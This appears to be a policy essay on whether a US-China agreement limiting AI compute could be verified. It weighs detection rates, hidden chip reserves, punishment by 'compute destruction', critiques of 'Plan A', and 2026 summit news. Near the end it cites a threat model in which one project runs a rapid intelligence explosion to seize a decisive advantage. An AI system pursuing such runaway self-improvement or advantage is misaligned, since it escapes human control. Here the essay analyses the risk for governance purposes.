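The temptation to cheat could also be small for both governments. A government that expects a secret superintelligence to escape its control would gain little from building one, and if that gain is below the value of compliance, detection isn't needed to deter it. But fear of AI may not remove the temptation, because a frightened government would probably want a low limit on everyone and could still see an advantage in being the only one to go slightly above it.

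### Why doubt could prevent a bargain

The best-known general account of the problem is *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. They argue that monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes unsafe, and that often no level of monitoring does both. They find this tension in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers' arms competition between the world wars, and the Cold War.

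Iraq shows how inspections can endanger the state that admits them. Its government suspected that UN inspectors were helping Washington spy on the people who protected Saddam Hussein, and American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop. A government that fears such spying has reasons to obstruct inspectors even if it has nothing left to hide.

For chips, the formula above gives the minimum amount of detection, and the host's security concerns set the maximum. Fab inspections could expose weaknesses that help Washington tighten export controls, so China's maximum may be below what the United States needs. The American maximum could be low too, because a list of data centres doing military work would also identify targets. The agreement needs each country's maximum to be above the other's minimum, because good visibility in one direction doesn't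 compensate for a lack of it in the other.

The best reply to Coe and Vaynman is that technology can widen this gap. For example, counting finished packages reveals less than touring the production line. *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that research now could reduce both the costs of verification and the security concerns about it. But it also predicts severe political difficulty with AI in weapons, and inspectors could hardly count every chip in a country without access to its armed forces, so better instruments would help with commercial data centres first.

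Dodge and Hochberg object that China would sign an agreement and ignore it, while courts and officials would make the United States comply. They also argue that China wants limits because it is behind, and that inspectors cannot meaningfully verify AI because the same model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They disclose that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the part of their article containing this second argument, from ideas developed in conversation with one of them.

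Their point about models is sound, but it concerns use, and chip accounting does not depend on what a chip is for. They list computing time among the things that inspections and ceilings cannot control, yet they recommend denying China chips and chipmaking tools, including chips already in circulation. Washington could not enforce that policy without knowing where the chips are, and by their own account enforcement is leaky now. If tracking is good enough to support a blockade, it should be some help to a treaty.

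The claim about law deserves more weight. An American president would find it hard to run a large secret programme in breach of a treaty for years without a leak or a lawsuit. If Beijing believed this, it could accept a lower chance of detecting American violations, though Washington would still need the same chance of detecting Chinese ones. But Dodge and Hochberg's confidence that American institutions rule out cheating is unlikely to persuade a government that knows how much the United States spends on classified projects.

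Suspicion on one side can create suspicion on the other, even if neither starts out wanting to cheat. Suppose the agreement is worth 10 to a government whose rival complies, and minus 30 to one whose rival secretly pulls ahead. If the government thinks there is a one in four chance that its rival will secretly pull ahead, compliance is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 30 = 0. If cheating gains 40 when undetected and loses 20 when caught, the detection rate needed to deter it rises from 50 to 67 per cent. At a detection rate of 60 per cent, a trusting government would comply, but a suspicious one would cheat. The suspicious government's rival could work this out and become suspicious too.

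### Benefits, disputes and punishment

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman thinks the two governments have to want the same deal before the odds of detecting cheating matter. Plan A gives China time and algorithms to catch up, which Washington may find unacceptable. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. In Friedman's view, verification cannot create a bargain if one side rejects how the bargain divides the benefits.

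In the model, monitoring raises p, but a government that gets a negative value from the agreement will not sign whatever p is. This is probably the most serious objection, and it has little to do with who owns a fab, since it would apply even if both countries bought all their chips from a third country.

Friedman also doubts that any system can spare governments from trusting someone. They would have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes. He notes that, by Plan A's own assessment, much of the core verification work has not started or is behind schedule. He is open to cooperation but would start with hotlines, limited visits to declared civilian clusters and concessions that either side could reverse.

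Replying to the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a member of Kokotajlo's group partly answered the doubt about a deal's benefits by arguing that whichever side is falling behind will have more reason to want one. If China catches up, its interest in a deal weakens, but America's grows. The critique puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and argues that Beijing probably doesn't expect to lose. Dodge and Hochberg, however, think China wants an agreement too much. These criticisms can't both be right, and a government unsure of winning a race has some reason to insure itself against losing.

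*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also objects that the plan describes how each country could see the other's AI research and destroy its data centres, but has no procedure for settling disputes before that point. In one episode, the Chinese and American leaders argue by telephone over a risky training method until they compromise. A missile launch appears on radar, but evidence of dangerous AI research might be a disagreement among experts. A gap in a chip inventory is also ambiguous, since it could be due to a clerical mistake, a smuggler or a state programme.

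Plan A would punish cheating through "mutually assured compute destruction". American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, each within the rival's reach, and the owner could also destroy its own equipment to prevent a seizure. Forethought thinks the victim of cheating might hesitate to destroy the cheater's data centres, because it would lose its own and the cheater might already have copied its new models to safety.

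The punishment would also hurt China more in relative terms. Under the plan, the United States would have 35 per cent of the world's compute by 2040 and China 20 per cent. After mutual destruction, each country would fall back on a reserve proportional to its compute before the deal. China's compute would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth. An American president who cheated could therefore reasonably hope that China would protest but take no further action.

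If fear of the consequences cuts the cheat's expected loss from punishment from 20 to 5, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 50 to 67 per cent. With no punishment at all, it rises to 75 per cent, assuming a cheat that is caught still gives up its gain. A small, automatic penalty, such as an agreed cut in chip deliveries, might deter more than a catastrophic one that nobody expects to be imposed.

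### Why doubt could make a bargain easier

Doubt on both sides can be useful to governments that do not trust each other. If neither can prove that it has declared all its chips, neither can claim that only the other is suspect, because both would face the same questions about old purchases and classified orders. A leader could also tell domestic critics that signing did not leave the country completely exposed.

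Li Bin, an arms control specialist at Tsinghua University, has explained China's secrecy about its nuclear arsenal partly as protection, since an attacker that doesn't know how many missiles China has can't be sure of destroying them all. By the same reasoning, some uncertainty about China's chips might discourage the United States from abandoning an agreement in the hope of an easy victory. The parallel is loose, because even a few surviving missiles can do terrible damage, while a few surviving chips may accomplish nothing against a rival with a hundred times as many.

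A hedge could also interrupt the spiral of suspicion described above. If a reserve of chips reduces the harm from a rival's cheating from 30 to 6, and the chance of cheating remains one in four, compliance is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 6 = 6 instead of 0. The detection rate needed to deter cheating then falls from 67 to 57 per cent, so the suspicious government complies when the actual rate is 60 per cent. If the rival's reserve also reduces the gain from cheating from 40 to 30, the required rate falls to 48 per cent.

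The hedge can be declared openly. Plan A's reserves, called cold storage, are declared stocks that both sides could use if the deal collapsed. A declared reserve is better than a hidden one because the rival knows its size and does not have to assume the worst. The difficulty is deciding how much each side gets. Reserves in proportion to existing compute would give the United States ten times as much as China, while equal reserves would require Washington to give up most of its lead. The two sides would not have to negotiate over hidden hedges, but they also could not limit them.

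Negotiators can also write limits that allow for error. In 1988 Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, told senators that verification was effective if it could reveal a militarily significant violation in time for the United States to respond. Under this standard, a treaty can tolerate violations too small to matter. For compute, negotiators might decide that no project with fewer than three million hidden H100-equivalents could overtake the declared laboratories in ten years. If each side could hide 1.5 million, both would be uncomfortable, but a hidden project of that size would not endanger either of them.

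Such an allowance would not last. If better algorithms halved the number of chips needed, the 1.5 million would fill it. The parties would have to find more of the hidden chips, slow the progress of algorithms or agree that the period of safety was over. Hidden chips wear out and become obsolete, which helps, but a state with its own fab might replace them.

The best argument against relying on hedges is in Forethought's analysis, which warns that one project could run an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, and gain a decisive advantage within a week. Anyone who feared this would be tempted to go first. Each side would then see the other's hedge as the start of an attack, so doubt on both sides would only make both afraid.

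The disagreement with Plan A is smaller than it first appears. Plan A's figure of more than a decade is for a small hidden stock of chips. Forethought is mostly concerned with what a country could do if it broke the rules using its declared data centres after years of growth in compute. On Plan A's own numbers, a breakdown in 2033 would make an intelligence explosion about 25 times faster than it would have been without the deal. Inspectors who know where every declared chip is could still be too slow to prevent that.

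*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* similarly distinguishes between the two risks. It cites a co-author's estimate of about a 50 per cent chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades in its first ten years. The post itself puts the chance that a covert project overtakes the deal, or is on course to, at around 20 per cent. Both figures are judgements about an untried version of the plan. But if they are even roughly right, governments should worry more about a rival leaving the agreement than about what it has hidden.

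Mutual doubt therefore seems tolerable while three million hidden chips could do little compared with the declared laboratories, but dangerous once a much smaller number could bring a quick victory. An agreement signed early would have more room for error than one signed during a crisis. Negotiators cannot learn from chip counts which situation they are in, because that depends on how fast AI research responds to additional compute, and specialists disagree about this.

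### Where the talks stand

The two governments are discussing much smaller steps. In September 2026 they agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and what Washington calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House expected the dialogue to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

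On 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

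Trump and Xi met on 19 November and discussed superintelligence. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but did not specify them. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, and no major breakthrough followed, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue in November, or whether the summit was the promised exchange.

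Xi's public position leaves room for further talks, though it does not commit China to counting chips or compute. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

Chips seem to have stayed outside the AI talks. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* noted that neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's account of the meeting mentioned them. Washington's new rule on Chinese access to chips in foreign data centres took effect the same day, and China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures. After the summit, Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips. Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no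 longer the best.

This separation makes the first steps easier, since officials can compare testing methods without settling the chip dispute. It cannot last if the talks reach limits on compute, because Beijing would presumably want to negotiate export controls before revealing its chip production.

An incident channel could still be useful before then. If a verifier found 50,000 chips missing, the two governments would need a way to ask each other about them before either assumed the worst. The channel is meant for serious AI incidents rather than inventory disputes, but officials who had used it a few times would at least know whom to call.

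Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. With the truce about to expire and new chip curbs in force, they are more likely to spend their time on export controls than on a plan to verify compute.
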